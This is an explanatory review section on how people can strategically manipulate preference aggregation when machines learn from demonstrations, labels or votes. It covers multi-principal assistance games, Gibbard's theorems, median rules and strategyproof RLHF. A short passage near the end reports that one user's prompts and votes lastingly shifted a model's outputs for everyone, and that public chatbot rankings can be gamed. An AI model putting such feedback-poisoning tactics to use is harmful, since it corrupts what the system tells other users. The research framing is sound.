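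In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared rules using Pew Research Center surveys of people in many countries. They trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, to predict how people would answer multiple-choice questions. Each country had its own reward, and they combined these by taking the average, the minimum, the maximum or an adaptive mixture that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. They recommend the adaptive mixture, but the differences were small and did not all favor it. When they trained the model to rank answers, the adaptive mixture produced a higher mean score than plain averaging (0.61 against 0.58), but the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging (0.47 against 0.45).

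Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these survey questions may be relatively easy to reconcile across countries, so sharper conflicts could reveal clearer differences between the rules. Each country's reward came from the overall distribution of its respondents' answers, so a minority within a country had no reward of its own, and even taking the minimum across countries could not protect it.

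## Demonstrators who act to influence the result

Most of the methods so far assume that people behave the same way whether or not a machine is learning from them. But a driver who knows her trips will train a car she shares with others has a reason to drive differently.

Acting to influence the result does little harm when there is only one demonstrator. In the office-supplies example from cooperative IRL, the human changed what they made to teach the robot, which worked because both had the same reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact many times but still share one reward. A machine that serves several people maximises some combination of their rewards, while each person may care only about their own. A misleading demonstration can then benefit the person who gives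 it and harm the others.

### The multi-principal assistance game

Fickinger and colleagues call this situation a multi-principal assistance game. In the version they analyse, N people each have a private reward function Rᵢ and demonstrate one trajectory ζᵢ. The robot observes all the demonstrations and then produces a trajectory of its own. Its designer wants that trajectory to have the highest sum of rewards, following the utilitarian rule. Person i instead chooses ζᵢ to maximise

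E[Rᵢ(g(ζ₁, …, ζ_N))]

where g is the mechanism that turns the demonstrations into the robot's behaviour, possibly with some randomness.

Ideally, g would be "straightforward". This means that each person, whatever their reward, has a demonstration that serves them at least as well as any other, no matter what everyone else does. Nobody would then gain by guessing how the others will behave. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, proved that very few mechanisms have this property. As Fickinger and colleagues apply his theorem to demonstrations, any straightforward mechanism must be a lottery over mechanisms of two kinds:

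- Unilateral: only one person's demonstration affects what the robot does.
- Duple: the robot can choose only between two fixed trajectories.

A robot that picks one of 100 drivers at random and copies that driver has a straightforward mechanism, but it can never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. A majority vote between passing on the left and on the right is also straightforward, but it works only after someone has ruled out every other option. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, had already shown that when there are more than two options, the only straightforward mechanisms that guarantee Pareto-optimal results are lotteries over dictators.

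### Pulling the average

Feature matching is neither unilateral nor duple, so people can manipulate it. The learner's policy reproduces the average features of all the demonstrations. If person i wants the robot's features to equal μᵢ, and the other people's demonstrations average m, the ideal demonstration has features

f(ζᵢ) = m + N(μᵢ − m)

The person therefore has to exaggerate their difference from the others N times over.

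Suppose five people share a car that learns to drive at the average of the speeds they demonstrate. Each person has a favourite speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. The road allows any speed from 30 to 100 km/h.

| Driver | Favourite speed | Everyone honest | Only Eve exaggerates | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
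| Cal | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Dee | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Eve | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Car's speed | | 58 | 64 | 60 |

Eve would have to drive at 130 to bring the average up to 70. She can't, so she drives at 100 and gets 64, which she prefers to 58. If the others also adjust their speeds to influence the average, they can reach the speeds in the last column, where nobody can gain by changing their speed again. The car ends up close to the honest average, but none of the five recordings shows its driver's favourite speed. Running IRL on each driver separately would not help, because it would infer five wrong rewards.

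One person has much less influence in a large group. Among 1,000 drivers, Eve's extra 30 km/h would raise the average by only 0.03 km/h. To shift it more, she would need to supply many more demonstrations, recruit allies or find a feature with no natural limit.

With many features, there may be no trajectory that matches the target exactly, so the manipulator looks for the closest one. Fickinger and colleagues express this as a least-squares problem over occupancies, with linear constraints. The problem is solvable in polynomial time, so they conclude that computational difficulty does not protect the learner. The solution minimises distance in features, which is only a proxy for what the manipulator wants, and in an earlier version of the paper they call it an approximate best response. In that version's test on a five-by-six grid, honesty was best for the second demonstrator when the first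 had similar tastes, but not when the first cared about a different feature.

A learner that used the median speed would remove Eve's incentive. The median of the five favourites is 60, and it stays there whether Eve drives at 70 or at 100. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) also notes that averages can reward misreporting, while medians resist it. The median's resistance is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because it holds only when people's preferences have a single peak, as they do here. Fickinger and colleagues argue that rewards for real tasks often have several peaks. A passenger might like 50 because it is comfortable and 90 because it is quick, but see little point in 70.

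### Demonstrations with real consequences

Their own remedy relies on the fact that demonstrating often matters to the demonstrator. Someone who records a trip also has to make the trip. Person i then maximises

β Rᵢ(ζᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(ζ₁, …, ζ_N))]

Here β is the weight a person puts on the consequences of the demonstration compared with the robot's later behaviour. It is different from the Boltzmann parameter, also written β, which measures how consistently someone chooses. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions.

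They state that every mechanism is straightforward when all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β > M. When each person makes a single choice, the reason is that choosing anything worse than your favourite loses you at least 1, multiplied by β, while the robot's behaviour can gain you at most M. Over a trajectory of T steps, however, the robot's behaviour can be worth up to T × M, so this argument needs β to exceed T × M. In their gridworld, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100. Ties are also an exception, since someone with two equally good favourites can still choose between them strategically.

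For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/δ, where δ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. If M is 10 and someone's best two options have rewards of 10 and 9.9, β has to be above 100. People who are almost indifferent between their top two options are the hardest to keep honest because they lose so little reward by lying.

A smaller weight can still help. Suppose three voters choose among three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each voter's values for the options, a ≥ b ≥ c, add up to 1. Lying can help a voter only when one of the other two votes for that voter's second choice and the other votes for the third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which gives the voter 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes that option win and gives the voter b. With β = 0, lying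 is better for the voter if b is above 1/3.

If each voter also receives the option they vote for, with β = 1, honesty is worth a + 1/3 and lying is worth 2b. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie when β = 0 but not when β = 1, when honesty is worth 0.83 and lying 0.80. Fickinger and colleagues proved that the share of all possible sets of values for which lying is worthwhile falls from one third to one ninth. The same calculation gives 1/(3 + 6β) for other weights, which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. These shares count all possible sets of values equally, so the proportion of real voters who would gain by lying may be higher or lower.

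Even when people choose honestly, their choices reveal only their favourites, so the robot can miss a compromise that is everybody's second choice. Fickinger and colleagues suggest a robot that gives people control in turn and carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it. People who prefer rewards sooner then choose options from best to worst, which reveals their rankings. With m options, the best possible sum of rewards is at most √(m log m) times the sum this robot achieves, up to a constant factor.

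### Ordinary behaviour

The remedy suits ordinary behaviour best, because people drive, shop and cook for their own reasons. But in their earlier version, Fickinger and colleagues note that β, the weight on demonstrations, rises with the number of demonstrations and falls with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. If a car learns from one year of driving and then drives for ten, β is about 0.1. In the three-voter example, that would leave 28% of the possible values manipulable.

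People can change some behaviour with almost no effort. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and different descriptions of how it learned their tastes. Those told it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour to such algorithms in daily life, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. These listeners were shaping only their own recommendations. If they had shared a playlist with people with different tastes, they would have had a further reason to exaggerate their preferences.

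People will also give up small sums of money to influence a machine. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) found that people rejected unfair offers more often when they knew their choices would train an AI, even one that only other people would encounter. Rejecting an offer of $3 out of $10 cost a participant 15 cents, and only if the computer drew that round from the 24 they played, so larger stakes might have changed their behaviour. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that people kept rejecting unfair offers after learning that their choices no longer trained an AI.

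These participants wanted fair machines, and their choices conveyed that, so it would be harsh to call them dishonest. But a learner that took the rejections as evidence of how much people value money would get the wrong answer.

Facing consequences for what they say can stop people from expressing sincere views as well as insincere ones. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would not have learned to make racist comments if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter messages. That is probably true, but people also hide unpopular opinions from their employers.

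### Paid labelling

Paid annotators are usually unaffected by the answers they choose, so β is close to zero. Many also have little reason to lie, since they may never use the chatbot. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who extend the developer's judgement to new cases from those who provide evidence and those who have authority of their own. The developer can check the first group's labels against its own judgement, but it has no easy way to check a label that is supposed to express the annotator's personal preference.

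An and Du point out that annotators who understand the aggregation rule can act strategically. In the earlier example of a hundred voters, answer B beat answer A by 140 Borda points to 120. If 21 of the 60 people who rank A over B over C falsely put C above B, B's total falls to 119 and A wins. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) finds that with m options, a lie under the Borda count can be worth up to m − 2 extra votes, which is one vote for three answers and 998 for a thousand. Language models can produce far more than a thousand answers.

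In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied labellers whose rewards are each a weighted sum of known features. They showed that two existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof, meaning a labeller can gain by misreporting. With the other method, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the group's welfare by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But they also proved that, with k labellers, a strategyproof method's worst-case welfare is at most 1/k of the best possible, even when everyone is honest.

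They propose fitting a reward to each person's labels and taking the median weight on each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. The most anyone can gain by lying then roughly halves each time the number of labels per person quadruples. This requires labels that cover the whole range of policies, and features that the developer can adjust independently. The second requirement would fail for a chatbot that can't be both very brief and very thorough. The median also approaches the average only if people's weights are spread evenly around it. In the earlier college chatbot example, a median rule would leave out the information about Pell Grants, even though the average value of that information is positive.

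Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They proved that, when each question has two possible answers, ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if rewards are linear, labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. The model affects everyone's welfare as if it picked a random labeller for each question and followed that person's choice, so a labeller who lied would only get a worse answer when they were picked.

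That protection depends on the model sampling answers with the probabilities it has learned. If the developer trains it to always give the highest-reward answer, the 21 voters can still gain by lying. When labels are noisy, people can also gain influence by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they are. Following a random labeller ignores how strongly people feel, so in the worst case it loses almost all the welfare that the best policy would provide. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited on real choices about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

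Developers could instead pay people to label honestly. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that several researchers have proposed this, though Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications. Payment is sometimes unnecessary. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that when two parties repeatedly curate a model's data under the specific rules it studies, neither can improve the long-run result for itself by misreporting its reward.

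Feedback from the public is harder to control than feedback from employees. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could lastingly change what a model tells everybody. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), people can also influence a public ranking of chatbots without lying about any answer, just by choosing which questions to ask.

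### Public consultation

People answer a public consultation because they want to affect the result, and answering requires very little of them, so exaggeration is tempting. It is hard to attach consequences to their answers. Charging a fee would silence poor people sooner than rich ones. A town could try a lower speed limit for a month and watch how people drive, but that would show how they behave under the limit, not whether they think it is right.

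Choosing participants at random, as for a citizens' assembly, stops a campaign from sending in thousands of copies of the same answer, but the chosen participants can still exaggerate. For a single number, such as a speed limit, the organisers could discourage exaggeration by asking for everyone's favourite and using the median. Plans with several parts are harder. If one resident wants the town to build only a pool, another only a library and a third only a park, the median answer on each is no, and the town builds nothing.
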